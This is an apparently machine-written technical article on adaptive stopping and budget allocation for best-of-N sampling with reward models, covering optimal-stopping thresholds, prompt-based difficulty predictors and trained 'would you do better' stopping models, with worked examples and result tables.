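# Adaptive stopping for best-of-N sampling with reward models, and the use of trained stopping models

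## Best-of-N sampling and the decision to stop

Best-of-N sampling improves a language model's answers without retraining the model. A language model generates text partly at random, so repeated runs on the same prompt produce different answers, some better than others. Best-of-N sampling draws N complete answers, called candidates, scores each with a separate trained model, and returns the highest-scoring one.

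Best-of-N sampling is simple and widely used, but it takes a lot of compute, because each candidate requires a full run of the language model and the system discards all but one. In *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) point out that operators also waste compute by fixing N in advance, since the system then generates all N candidates even when the prompt is easy or a good answer has already turned up. Adaptive best-of-N methods let the number of candidates vary from prompt to prompt. Some train an additional model to help decide how many to generate, while others use only the scores.

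### Scoring the candidates

Skywork, a developer of openly available scoring models, gives a small example in the documentation of its 2024 models. In the prompt, Jane has 12 apples, gives 4 to a friend, buys 1 more and then shares all her apples equally with her two siblings, and the question is how many each person gets. One candidate divides nine apples among three people and answers 3. Another divides the nine apples between two people. In Skywork's published output, its model with 8 billion parameters scores the correct candidate at 13.69 and the faulty one at −9.19, so best-of-N sampling with N = 2 returns the correct answer. Skywork's larger model, with 27 billion parameters, scores the same two texts at 4.59 and −18.13. Both models score the correct answer about 23 points higher than the faulty one, but the larger model's scores are both about 9 points lower, so a reader cannot tell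 from the number 4.59 alone whether it is a good score.

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and produces a score, which should be higher for better answers to that prompt. Developers often train reward models on pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which people prefer one answer to the other. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) note in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* that this training captures only relative preferences within a prompt, so raw scores are not comparable between prompts. This makes it hard to use a rule such as "stop at a score of 10".

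When an answer is simply right or wrong, the scorer can be a verifier, which estimates the probability that the answer is correct. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier for school mathematics on sampled solutions labelled by whether the final answer was correct. At test time, they drew 100 candidates for each problem and returned the one with the highest verifier score. *V-STaR* (2024) calls the same kind of verifier an outcome-supervised reward model and the selection step "Best-of-k". For stopping, the important difference from a preference reward model is that verifier scores can be compared across prompts, at least if the verifier's probabilities match observed frequencies. A preference score such as 13.69 can be interpreted only relative to other scores for the same prompt.

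### Diminishing returns

Converting rewards to percentiles makes it possible to measure how much one more candidate adds, regardless of the reward model's scale. An answer's reward percentile is the share of new answers to the same prompt that would score lower. If ties are rare, a random candidate's percentile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The probability that all N candidates fall below a level u is then u^N, so the best of them has an expected percentile of N/(N + 1).

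One candidate therefore gives 0.5 on average, two give 0.667, four give 0.8, nine give 0.9 and ninety-nine give 0.99. Going from N to N + 1 candidates adds 1/((N + 1)(N + 2)). The second candidate adds 0.167, the tenth adds 0.009 and the hundredth adds about 0.0001, although each takes the same compute to generate.

The formula describes only rank. Moving from the 90th to the 99th percentile may improve the answer greatly on a prompt where the language model occasionally produces something excellent, but make no noticeable difference where all its answers are similar. A higher score also does not guarantee a better answer. *Whether or Where?* (2026) shows that with an imperfect reward model, true quality can peak at a finite N.

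Tasks with right-or-wrong answers show how the benefit of another candidate varies between prompts, which percentiles hide. Suppose that each candidate is correct with probability p and that the verifier never errs. After N candidates, another one helps only if it is correct and all the earlier ones were wrong, which happens with probability p(1 − p)^N. On an easy problem with p = 0.5, the first candidate raises the chance of success by 0.5 and the sixth by only 0.016. On a hard problem with p = 0.05, the first raises it by 0.05 and the sixth still raises it by 0.039. Drawing six candidates for both problems is therefore too many for the easy one and may well be too few for the hard one.

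### Allocation, stopping and pruning

A system can save computation before it draws any candidates, between candidates, or partway through one. Budget allocation happens before sampling. The system fixes the number of candidates for each prompt, typically by dividing a total budget across many prompts, and draws that many regardless of their scores. A stopping rule operates between candidates, using the results so far to decide after each candidate or batch whether to draw more. Pruning abandons unfinished candidates based on the text generated so far. Jacobson and colleagues treat pruning as a separate technique that could run alongside their stopping rule.

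Allocation can exploit differences between prompts, but if the third of twenty allotted candidates happens to be excellent, the system still generates the other seventeen. A stopping rule can react to the excellent candidate, so it can save computation even when every prompt is equally hard. Some designs fall between the two. Jacobson and colleagues, for example, draw one batch, then use its scores and the time it took to decide whether to draw a second batch and how large to make it.

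Majority-vote methods use agreement between answers, instead of reward, to decide when to stop sampling. For example, a baseline in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) stops once the most common answer leads every other answer by a set number of votes.

The simplest stopping rule based on reward is a fixed threshold. One experiment in *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) stops at the first candidate whose reward is at least 1.25 times the median reward in a calibration sample. This rule is easy to run, but the factor of 1.25 is a convention, and its effect depends on the reward model's arbitrary zero point. If the median were −4, the threshold would be −5, which is below the median. A better threshold would be based on the compute needed to generate another candidate and the improvement that candidate is likely to bring.

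### The optimal threshold for a known distribution

Suppose that the operator knows how rewards are distributed for a given prompt. Let R be the reward of a fresh candidate, z the best reward so far, and c the cost of drawing and scoring one candidate, in the same units as the reward. The aim is to maximise the final best reward minus the total cost. One more candidate raises the best reward by R − z if R is larger than z. Otherwise it changes nothing, since the system keeps its old best. The expected rise, or marginal reward, is E[max(R − z, 0)]. The optimal rule is to stop as soon as

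E[max(R − z, 0)] ≤ c

and to draw again otherwise.

Looking one candidate ahead is enough to decide when to stop, because z never falls. The marginal reward shrinks as z rises, so if it is below c for the next draw, it will be below c for every later draw, and a longer series would also lose on average. If the marginal reward of the next draw is above c, drawing once and then stopping is already better than stopping at once. The rule therefore reduces to a single threshold τ, the value at which E[max(R − τ, 0)] = c, and the system draws until a candidate's reward reaches τ.

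This is a special case of a result from economics. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) describes Pandora facing several closed boxes, each with its own opening fee and known distribution of rewards. She may open as many as she likes, in any order, but keeps only the best reward. Weitzman assigns each box a "reservation price", which equals τ in the equation above if the contents appear without delay. He proves that Pandora should next open the closed box with the highest reservation price, and should stop once her best reward exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed. He described the rule for identical boxes as already well known, and his own contribution was the rule for boxes that differ. As Kalayci and colleagues explain, best-of-N sampling from one language model is the case of identical boxes. Each generation opens a box, the reward model's score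 is the reward inside, and every box has the same reward distribution and fee.

The threshold stays constant throughout the search. Ten poor candidates in a row are no reason to lower it, because the operator already knows the distribution and past draws don't change the odds of the next one. Only the upper end of the distribution affects the threshold. Weitzman, who calls the threshold the reservation price, points out that rearranging the probabilities below it leaves it unchanged, while a wider spread at the top raises it. A language model whose answers to a prompt vary widely in score should therefore have a higher threshold than one with the same average and little variation.

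For a right-or-wrong task with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the equation becomes p(1 − τ) = c, so τ = 1 − c/p. If p is greater than c, the system should draw candidates until it finds a correct answer, which takes 1/p candidates on average. If p is smaller than c, it should not draw any candidates.

### A worked example

Suppose rewards are percentiles, uniform between 0 and 1, and each candidate carries a penalty of 0.02. A new candidate beats the current best reward, z, with probability 1 − z, and the average improvement when it does is (1 − z)/2. The expected gain from one more candidate is therefore (1 − z)²/2. Setting this equal to 0.02 gives 1 − z = 0.2, so the stopping threshold is 0.8.

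Each candidate reaches the threshold with probability 0.2, so the system draws five candidates on average. The accepted candidate's score is uniformly distributed between 0.8 and 1, so its mean is 0.9. Subtracting 0.02 for each draw leaves a mean net value of 0.8, which equals the threshold. Jacobson and colleagues note that this equality holds for the optimal rule in general. For uniform scores and a deduction of c per draw, they give a threshold of 1 − √(2c) and a mean of 1/√(2c) draws.

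A fixed plan with N candidates has a net value of N/(N + 1) − 0.02N.

| Plan | Mean number of candidates | Mean final score | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed N = 5 | 5 | 0.833 | 0.733 |
| Fixed N = 6 | 6 | 0.857 | 0.737 |
| Fixed N = 7 | 7 | 0.875 | 0.735 |
| Fixed N = 9 | 9 | 0.900 | 0.720 |
| Stop at 0.8 | 5 | 0.900 | 0.800 |

The best fixed plan is N = 6, with a net value of about 0.737. To match the stopping rule's mean score of 0.9, a fixed plan needs nine candidates instead of five, so the stopping rule uses 44% fewer. Jacobson and colleagues derive the saving at equal mean score as 1/2 − 1/(2N), which approaches one half as N grows. All the prompts in this example have the same score distribution, so the saving comes entirely from responding to chance variation in the candidates' scores.

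The mean is five candidates, but the number varies widely: one prompt in five needs only one, and about one in nine needs more than ten. The draws also come one after another, whereas a fixed batch can run in parallel. *Batched Pandora's Box* (Dughmi, Kalayci and colleagues, 2026) shows that the threshold still applies when candidates arrive in batches and each batch has a setup cost. If the system can sample repeatedly from the same source, it should repeat the batch with the highest reservation value until a result exceeds that value.

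### When the distribution is unknown

In practice the operator does not know the reward distribution. Kalayci and colleagues describe it as implicit in the weights of the language model, and it can only be accessed by sampling. It also changes with the prompt: they found large differences in median reward across 100 prompts even with the same model. Using percentiles does not remove the difficulty, because finding that a score of 13.69 lies at the 80th percentile for the apple problem requires the scores of other answers to that problem, and stopping early is meant to avoid that extra sampling.

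A similar problem arises in tasks where answers are either right or wrong. If p is the probability that a candidate is correct, fifteen wrong answers in a row are unsurprising whether p is 0.05 (a 46% chance) or 0.01 (an 86% chance). But with a penalty of 0.02 per candidate, the system should keep sampling if p is 0.05 and should never have started if p is 0.01.

Adaptive stopping can lose much of its benefit when the score distribution has to be estimated. Jacobson and colleagues simulated a policy with at most two batches per prompt and no penalty for latency. When the policy was given each best score's rank within a large pool of answers, it matched the reward of best-of-N sampling at N = 40 with 25.0% fewer candidates. When the rank was estimated, the saving fell to 10.1%.

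One response is to train an auxiliary stopping model to predict the gain from further sampling. *GainCtrl* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents, language models that carry out tasks over many steps. At checkpoints within an attempt, a predictor estimates the remaining gain, and the controller ends the attempt if the estimate is at or below a threshold tuned on validation tasks. Kalayci and colleagues instead use a training-free rule, which needs no trained model beyond the reward model and estimates the distribution from the scores as they arrive. Their rule needs a minimum number of candidates before it can make an estimate, whereas a trained predictor can make one before the first draw if the prompt alone reveals enough about the answers to come.

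## Predicting from the prompt how many samples will pay

It is often possible to tell from a prompt how hard it will be, before the language model generates anything. Almost any coding model can write a test for whether an integer is even at the first attempt, while balancing a binary tree may take several attempts, and every attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis will fail. A trained predictor that picks up such differences can give a hopeless prompt no candidates at all, whereas a rule based on observed rewards has to generate some to find out that the prompt is hopeless. Unlike such a rule, the predictor also sets the number of candidates in advance, so the system can generate them all in parallel.

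*Learning How Hard to Think* (Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for this approach and is the source of the three examples above. Its first version came out in October 2024, and its results describe open models of that time, with between 2 and 15 billion parameters.

### Training the predictor

Training starts with many answers to each training prompt. For maths, Damani and colleagues drew 128 answers to each of 15,000 problems and marked each answer right or wrong. For code, they drew 100 programs for each of 10,000 contest problems and counted a program as correct only if it passed all of the problem's unit tests. For chat, they drew 8 replies to each of 50,000 prompts and scored them with a reward model.

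These answers show how much each extra candidate is worth. Let q(x, b) be the expected best reward from b candidates for prompt x. The marginal reward of the b-th candidate is then

Δ_b = q(x, b) − q(x, b − 1).

A stopping rule calculates the marginal reward from the best score so far. A prediction made before sampling has no scores to use, so Δ_b, the marginal reward of the b-th candidate, is an average over the possible scores of the first b − 1 candidates. For chat, Damani and colleagues estimated this average by resampling the eight stored replies to each prompt.

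The predictor is trained to map a prompt to its whole list of marginal rewards, from the first candidate up to a maximum. Damani and colleagues tried two designs. One is a two-layer neural network that reads the generator's last hidden state, the vector of internal activations it produces while processing the prompt. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026), which trains similar predictors in ten languages, explains that the state is read at the end of the prompt because the final token can draw on the entire input. The generator has to compute this state anyway, so the network adds almost no computation. The other design is a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that adapts the generator itself to the prediction task. It needs slightly more computation, but still little compared with generating an answer. Damani and colleagues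 used the adapter for maths and the small network for code and chat.

Tasks with right-or-wrong answers need only one prediction per prompt, the probability λ that a single candidate is correct. The chance of at least one success in b candidates is 1 − (1 − λ)^b, and subtracting the chance for b − 1 candidates leaves the gain from the b-th:

Δ_b = λ(1 − λ)^(b−1).

The paper prints the exponent as b, but under its own definition of marginal reward, that exponent gives the gain from candidate b + 1. Implemented as printed, the formula would value the first candidate at 0.25 instead of 0.5 when λ = 0.5, but would hardly change its value when λ = 0.01, so it would shift more of the budget towards hard prompts. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) writes the gain from candidate k + 1 as λ(1 − λ)^k, with γ in place of λ, which agrees with the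 derivation here.

### Dividing the budget

Suppose a batch of n prompts has a total budget of Bn candidates, or an average of B per prompt. The allocator assigns candidates one at a time, each to the prompt with the largest predicted gain from its next candidate, until the budget runs out.

This greedy procedure is optimal if each prompt's marginal rewards fall from one candidate to the next. No allocation can gain more than the sum of the Bn largest marginal rewards in the batch. When the rewards fall, each prompt's largest gains come first, so the allocator can take exactly those Bn gains without skipping any candidates. When they do not fall, the procedure can choose a worse allocation. Suppose the budget is two candidates, and one prompt has predicted gains of 0.1 and then 0.6, while another has gains of 0.2 and 0.2. The greedy allocator gives both candidates to the second prompt and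 gains 0.4, but giving both to the first would have gained 0.7.

Damani and colleagues claimed in their 2024 preprint that the greedy step is always optimal because the permitted allocations form a matroid, a structure on which greedy selection is guaranteed to work. But a matroid must permit every subset of a permitted selection, and an allocation can't include a prompt's third candidate without the first two. In the conference version, they drop the claim and assume decreasing marginal benefits instead. This assumption holds for true best-of-N rewards, since the expected maximum of independent draws rises by less with each draw. A network that predicts each marginal reward separately could still predict one that is larger than the one before it. This cannot happen when the network predicts a single λ, because the marginal reward λ(1 − λ)^(b−1) never increases with b.

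The table applies the procedure to three prompts with known success probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05.

| Mean budget per prompt | Candidates at λ = 0.5 | Candidates at λ = 0.2 | Candidates at λ = 0.05 | Mean success, greedy | Mean success, equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 31.7% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 59.3% | 57.1% |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 79.9% | 76.4% |

At a budget of 1, the easy prompt gets two of the three candidates and the hard one gets none. At a budget of 10, the hard prompt gets half of the candidates. Damani and colleagues saw the same shift on real problems, which they sorted into easy, medium and hard thirds by predicted success. Most of a small budget went to the easy and medium thirds, and most of a large one went to the hard third.

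This procedure, called online allocation, needs the whole batch of prompts at once. The offline version handles prompts one at a time. The developer sets aside some of the training prompts, sorts them into bins by predicted gain, and solves the allocation problem once, requiring that all prompts in a bin get the same number of candidates. In use, the system predicts the gain for a new prompt, finds its bin and looks up the number. The budget then holds only on average, and the system can exceed it if the mix of prompts changes.

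### Results on maths, code and chat

Damani and colleagues also tested the method on maths problems from the NuminaMath collection, using the specialised maths model Mathstral-7B. With an average budget of 8 candidates or more, online and offline allocation both matched the success rate of ordinary best-of-N sampling with 25–50% less compute. Below 8, the improvement was marginal. The two versions performed almost identically. On the MATH benchmark, with an adapter trained on 7,500 of its problems, the method cut compute by up to half while reaching a comparable success rate.

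These maths experiments used an oracle verifier instead of a reward model. It compared the candidates with the known solution, and a problem counted as solved if any candidate was correct. The savings therefore apply to the chance of generating at least one correct answer. A real reward model may fail to pick that answer out, and the risk grows when one correct candidate sits among a hundred wrong ones. Anyone who already has the solution does not need the language model, and the authors acknowledge that such verifiers will generally be unavailable. The checking procedure also mislabelled some answers. The code experiments are closer to practical use because a programmer can often run unit tests without having a correct program.

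On code, with a 15-billion-parameter StarCoder model, the online and offline versions both did much better than best-of-N with a fixed N at average budgets below 8 candidates per problem. At higher budgets the offline version stayed ahead, but the online version solved fewer problems than fixed N, despite its trained predictor.

Chat was the only one of the three domains in which a reward model scored the candidates. On the full test set of 5,000 prompts, online allocation saved between 0 and 10% of the compute at equal average reward. The paper's main text gives the generator as Gemma-7B and its appendix as Gemma-2B. Better prediction would have helped only up to a point, since an oracle that knew every prompt's true marginal rewards saved 15–25%. (On a subset chosen for extreme variance in reward, the trained predictor saved 25–40%.)

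Chat rewards also may not be comparable across prompts. As Jacobson and colleagues define it, a reward model only has to give higher scores to better answers to the same prompt, so its scale can differ between prompts. The marginal reward is a difference between two scores for the same prompt, which cancels any constant added to all of that prompt's scores but not a difference in scale. If the reward model spreads its scores more widely on one prompt than on another, the allocator will give that prompt more candidates, whether or not a reader would notice a larger improvement.

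The small savings on chat fit the results of *When Does Reallocating a Sampling Budget Pay?* (Bae, 2026), which studied neural networks that propose many routes for the travelling salesman problem and keep the shortest. The benefit of splitting the sampling budget unevenly depended on how much the problems in a workload differed in difficulty, and their average difficulty did not predict it. On problems like those in training, the best possible split removed at most 2.5% of the total excess route length. When half the problems came from an unfamiliar type, it removed 12–13% for the two networks that performed badly on that type and 0.5% for a third that performed well.

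### How accurate the predictions were

Damani and colleagues also tested the predictors separately from the allocator, by checking how often they placed a prompt on the correct side of the median difficulty. The predictors were right 84% of the time for maths and 74% for code, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper does not include this figure for best-of-N on chat.

A second test compares prediction losses. On maths, a predictor that gave every prompt the same average value would have a loss of 0.69, the trained predictor had 0.48, and a perfect one would have 0.34. On code, the corresponding losses were 0.58, 0.33 and 0.20. The trained predictors therefore closed about 60% of the gap between the constant and perfect predictors on maths, and about 66% on code. This suggests that the hidden state carries a good deal of information about whether the generator will succeed. The allocator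 failed on code even though the hidden state was at least as informative there as on maths.

### Why hopeless prompts absorb the budget

About half of the coding problems had a measured success rate of zero, compared with 5% of the maths problems. The median for code was therefore at or near zero, so the 74% accuracy is roughly how often the predictor correctly distinguished problems with no successful samples from those with at least one.

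Suppose that a hopeless problem has a predicted λ of 0.01 instead of zero. This small error matters because the predicted gain from each new candidate falls slowly as failures accumulate, from 0.01 for the first candidate to 0.01 × 0.99^24, or 0.00786, for the 25th. For a problem with λ = 0.5, the predicted gain is 0.0156 for the sixth candidate but only 0.00781 for the seventh. The allocator therefore gives the hopeless problem 25 candidates before it gives the solvable one its seventh.

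This also explains why the damage appears only at high budgets. When candidates are scarce, the allocator can give them all to problems where the expected gain is well above 0.01, so a problem with a predicted λ of 0.01 gets none. As the budget grows, the expected gain from another candidate on the solvable problems falls below 0.01, and the hopeless problems with slightly positive predictions all start to receive candidates at about the same time.

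An allocator that picks the largest predicted gains will tend to pick overestimates. Bae found the same effect in the routing experiments, where optimising on noisy estimates of the gains overstated the benefit of reallocation by 0.7–1.5 percentage points, compared with a true benefit of between 1.1% and 1.6%.

Even when predictions are right on average, the formula overstates the return on a large allotment whenever problems with different success rates share one prediction. Damani and colleagues describe their predictors as well calibrated, but suppose a predictor assigns λ = 0.01 to a group in which 80% of the problems are hopeless and 20% have a true λ of 0.05. The prediction is perfectly calibrated, because the group's average is exactly 0.01. The formula then gives each problem a 22% chance of being solved within 25 candidates, but the true average for the group is 20% of 1 − 0.95^25,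 or about 14%.

Offline bins limit the waste from prediction errors by giving similar-looking prompts the same budget. If the predictor assigns λ = 0 to 90 of 100 hopeless problems and λ = 0.01 to the other ten, online allocation can waste 250 candidates on those ten before a problem with λ = 0.5 gets its seventh. If all 100 share a bin, the average predicted gain from a first candidate for each is only 0.001, and the problem with λ = 0.5 gets nine candidates before the bin gets any. Success rates measured on the set-aside prompts can correct the estimate further, since they would show a gain of zero. However, a hard but solvable problem in the same bin would also get no candidates.

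Coarse categories have also worked better in a related task. *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) predicts from hidden states how long a model's reasoning should be, and limits its length before generation begins. Allocating by broad difficulty class beat allocating by finer length predictions at every budget tested.

### Later predictors

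Several later systems use predictions from the prompt to make other choices besides the number of candidates. In *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute*, Huang, Damani and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer network to estimate the accuracy of many decoding strategies on a given prompt, including best-of-N sampling, majority voting and beam search, which builds answers step by step and keeps the most promising partial ones. The system subtracts penalties for the expected number of tokens and the expected delay from each estimate, then runs the strategy with the highest result. The generator was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and the problems again came from NuminaMath. A trained reward model scored the candidates, which removes the main weakness of the earlier maths experiment. The adaptive system was more accurate for the tokens and time it used than any fixed strategy, but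 it still fell short of the oracle, which Huang and colleagues attribute to errors in the accuracy predictor.

*BEST-Route* (Ding, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) chooses a model as well as N. Its predictor, a separate network with 44 million parameters, reads the prompt and estimates, for each cheap model and each n up to 5, the probability that the best of n answers will be at least as good as one answer from GPT-4o. The system picks the cheapest combination whose probability exceeds a threshold, and calls GPT-4o if there is none. Compared with always using GPT-4o, it cut costs by 60% while the average reward score fell by 0.8%. Much of that saving comes from replacing an expensive model with cheap ones, so it is not comparable with the 25–50% for maths. The 0.8% should also be treated with some caution, because the reward model that measured it had supplied the training labels for the predictor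 and for the smaller reward model that picked the answers.

Other work uses difficulty prediction for different decisions. *DiffAdapt* (2025) sorts prompts into easy, normal and hard from the hidden state, and picks a reasoning style and a token limit for each class. *TRACE* (2026) uses a difficulty predictor during reinforcement learning to decide which prompts get more attempts. In one test on a question-answering benchmark, allocating attempts between prompts raised average accuracy only from 49.5% to 49.8%. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* also trains its predictor for reinforcement learning, then applies it to best-of-N sampling with no further training. It follows the allocation strategy of Damani and colleagues, using three bins to give fewer samples to prompts that look easy or unsolvable and more to those in between.

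Prediction from the prompt may be harder with models that reason at length before answering. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear predictors on the hidden states of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with adjustable reasoning effort. They scored each predictor by how often it ranked a problem the model solved above one it failed, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On maths with a majority vote over five answers, raising the effort from low to high increased accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the predictor's score fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small non-linear network scored 0.76 at high effort.

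Predictions were worse for the success rate of a single attempt, which is the quantity a best-of-N allocator needs. On a set of competition problems, the rank correlation between predicted and measured success rates fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.40 at high effort, and it was only 0.11 for the non-linear network. The labels may be partly responsible. Lugoloobi and colleagues drew just five answers per problem from this model, against 50 from the smaller ones, and five answers cannot reliably distinguish a success rate of 0.9 from one of 0.99. Another possible reason is that the hidden state at the end of the prompt precedes all of the reasoning, and a model that reasons for longer has more chances to recover from a bad start or go wrong.

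### A budget fixed before the first score

Later work cites Damani and colleagues' predictor as an auxiliary stopping model. It fits that label in the broad sense, since it is trained to estimate whether more candidates are worth drawing. But it allocates a budget, setting the number of candidates before the system scores any of them.

The last row of the table shows how many extra candidates this can require. The three prompts receive 5, 10 and 15 candidates, or 30 in total. Suppose the system instead treated these numbers as upper limits, checked each candidate with a perfect verifier as it arrived, and stopped at the first correct one. It would draw about 1.9, 4.5 and 10.7 candidates on average, or 17.1 in total, with the same success rate. Damani and colleagues had such verifiers in their maths and code experiments, but compared their method only with a fixed N and an oracle allocator.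 Their savings are therefore relative to a fixed N, and might be smaller relative to a system that stops once an answer passes. Such a system would have to wait for each result before starting the next candidate, which allocation avoids.

A system can also divide a budget using feedback instead of a trained predictor. *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (2025) treats the division as a bandit problem, where the system starts without knowing how hard any prompt is and adapts its allocation as it goes. Bae drew 20 samples for every routing problem out of an average budget of 100, fitted a curve to the results and used it to divide the rest. On the mixed workloads, this recovered 88–93% of the benefit of a perfect split for the two networks that struggled with the unfamiliar problems. For the third network, nearly all of them were equally easy, and using samples for the trial lost more than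 a perfect split could have gained.

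## Training the model to say whether another attempt would be better

A budget predictor uses only the prompt, but once the language model has produced an answer, that answer also helps show whether to try again. Sampling might stop after a clean solution to an easy problem but continue after a muddled one. In *Adaptive Inference-Time Compute*, Manvi, Singh and Ermon (2024) trained a language model to judge from its own answers whether another attempt would be better. On school mathematics problems, their stopping rule kept most of the accuracy gained by drawing 16 candidates while drawing between one and four on average. This early result, published in October 2024, comes from one model with 8 billion parameters and one benchmark.

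### Wins, losses and ties

To build the training data, Manvi and colleagues took real user prompts from LMSYS, which runs a public site for comparing chatbots, and sampled two answers to each from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model made by Meta. ArmoRM, an existing reward model trained on about a million preferences or ratings, scored both answers. If the scores differed by more than 0.01, the higher-scoring answer won and the other lost. Otherwise, the two answers tied.

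About 40% of the pairs were ties, meaning that the model's second attempt went about as well as its first. If most pairs for a prompt tie, drawing more answers will rarely help. Suppose 90% of the pairs for an easy prompt tie and the rest split evenly between wins and losses. A typical answer then wins or ties 95% of the time, which is a good reason to stop. A model trained only on the pairs with a winner would predict a 50% chance of winning, the same as for a prompt whose answers vary widely.

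Two failed attempts at an impossible problem also tie, so a tie does not mean that the answers are good. Stopping is still the right decision in that case, because another attempt would not help.

Manvi and colleagues report the size of the dataset inconsistently and do not explain the difference. The introduction describes about 30,000 preferences, but the experimental section describes 50,000 prompts with pairs of answers. The smaller number may leave out ties, since 30,000 pairs would have a winner if each prompt supplied one pair and 40% of the pairs tied.

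They also never tested whether ties improve stopping. They did compare training targets on a much smaller dataset of about 600 preferences, but only for picking the best of 16 answers. Accuracy on maths was 88.6% when the model predicted a win or tie and 88.5% when it predicted a win with ties excluded, so ties evidently matter little for ranking answers. The claim that they matter for stopping rests on the argument above.

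### From "No" to a probability

To turn the pairs into training examples, Manvi and colleagues appended the question "Would you do better if you started over?" to each answer. They fine-tuned Llama to reply "No" after an answer that had won or tied, and "Yes" after one that had lost. A tied pair gives two examples of "No" and a pair with a winner gives one of each, so about 70% of the correct replies were "No". The question also listed the two permitted replies. When the question was badly worded, the model also learned to reply "Yes" or "No" to unrelated requests. The training set included answers cut off partway, so that the model could also judge unfinished attempts.

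In use, the system appends the same question to a new candidate and reads off the probabilities that the model assigns to the two replies. The score is

P("No") / (P("No") + P("Yes")).

Each training label records the result of a single comparison. An answer that beats or ties nine out of ten fresh answers would get the label "No" in nine out of ten comparisons, so a model that predicts the labels accurately should give "No" a probability of 0.9. The score therefore estimates the win-or-tie probability, the chance that a fresh answer would not be clearly better. ArmoRM supplied the labels for fine-tuning, but the system doesn't need it afterward.

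Jacobson and colleagues point out that the win-or-tie probability is a predicted reward percentile, apart from the tie tolerance. The tolerance can make a large difference. If all the answers to a prompt score within 0.01 of each other, their percentiles still range from 0 to 1, but they all have a win-or-tie probability of 1.

On tasks with right-or-wrong answers, stopping at a high win-or-tie probability can be optimal. Suppose that a new answer is correct with probability p, that correct answers tie with each other, and that wrong ones do too. A correct answer then has a win-or-tie probability of 1, and a wrong one has 1 − p. With a threshold of 1 − c, the system stops after a correct answer, and also after a wrong one if p is less than c. Once the system has drawn its first candidate, this matches the optimal rule for a cost of c per candidate, where a correct answer is worth 1. A threshold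 of 0.98 therefore corresponds to a cost of 0.02, and a threshold of 0.92 to a cost of 0.08. At 0.92, the system would give up after one wrong answer on a problem that the model solves one time in twenty.

### The stopping algorithm

The system draws candidates in batches of 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8, so the total doubles with each batch after the first. After each batch, it calculates the win-or-tie probability of every new candidate. It stops sampling if any candidate exceeds the threshold or the total reaches 16. When sampling ends, it returns the candidate with the highest win-or-tie probability. Doubling the total limits sampling to five rounds, but the system cannot stop in the middle of a batch, so it may draw up to seven more candidates than it needed.

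The temperature, which controls how random the generation is, also changes from batch to batch. It is 0 for the first candidate, so the model chooses its most likely next token at every step and gives the same first answer on every run. If that answer is not good enough, the temperature rises to 0.5 for the next batch, then to 0.75, 0.875 and 0.9375, which makes later candidates more varied. Manvi and colleagues call this schedule annealing.

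By definition, the win-or-tie probability compares an answer with a fresh one from the same distribution. The schedule departs from this definition by raising the temperature, so the next candidate comes from a different distribution.

The threshold has to be close to 1 because the probability covers only one more attempt. An answer with a win-or-tie probability of 0.92 has an 8% chance of losing to the next attempt, but a 71% chance of losing to at least one of the next 15. At 0.98, the chance of losing to at least one of the next 15 is 26%. These figures assume that the predictions are calibrated, but Manvi and colleagues did not measure calibration.

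### Results on GSM8K

Manvi and colleagues tested the stopping rule on GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems, although the training prompts came from general chat. One random candidate was correct 84.2% of the time. Drawing 16 and picking the one with the highest win-or-tie probability raised this to 91.0%. The last column shows how much of this 6.8-percentage-point improvement remained at each threshold.

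| Threshold | Mean candidates | Mean batches | Accuracy | Share of best-of-16 gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 89.2% | 73.5% |
| 0.96 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 89.9% | 83.8% |
| 0.98 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 90.8% | 97.1% |
| 0.99 | 6.8 | 2.9 | 90.8% | 97.1% |
| 1.00 | 16.0 | 5.0 | 91.0% | 100% |

At a threshold of 0.98, the rule came within 0.2 points of best-of-16 while drawing fewer than a quarter as many candidates. The shares in the last column are less precise than they look, since a one-point change in accuracy moves them by almost 15 points.

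In the first row, a mean of 1.1 batches implies that only about one problem in ten went beyond the first candidate, so most of the final answers were generated at temperature zero. The baseline of 84.2% is for a randomly sampled answer. If the zero-temperature answer is more accurate than a random one, part of the 73.5% does not come from stopping. The paper's tables don't give the accuracy of the zero-temperature answer alone. Without the temperature schedule, the same threshold used 1.4 candidates on average and kept 55.9% of the gain. At a threshold of 0.98, the schedule did not change accuracy and used 0.4 fewer candidates on average.

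### Why stopping on the raw reward failed

In the most informative experiment, Manvi and colleagues replaced the win-or-tie probability with ArmoRM's own score. They stopped sampling once a candidate's reward passed a fixed threshold, and set the thresholds so that the mean number of candidates matched that of the win-or-tie rule. Neither rule used the temperature schedule. The last column shows the accuracy of fixed best-of-N at the nearest N they tested.

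| Mean candidates | Stop on win-or-tie probability | Stop on ArmoRM score | Fixed N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 88.0% | 86.9% | – |
| 2.2 | 89.9% | 87.9% | 87.7% (N = 2) |
| 4.1 | 90.8% | 89.0% | 88.9% (N = 4) |
| 6.9 | 91.0% | 89.9% | 89.9% (N = 8) |

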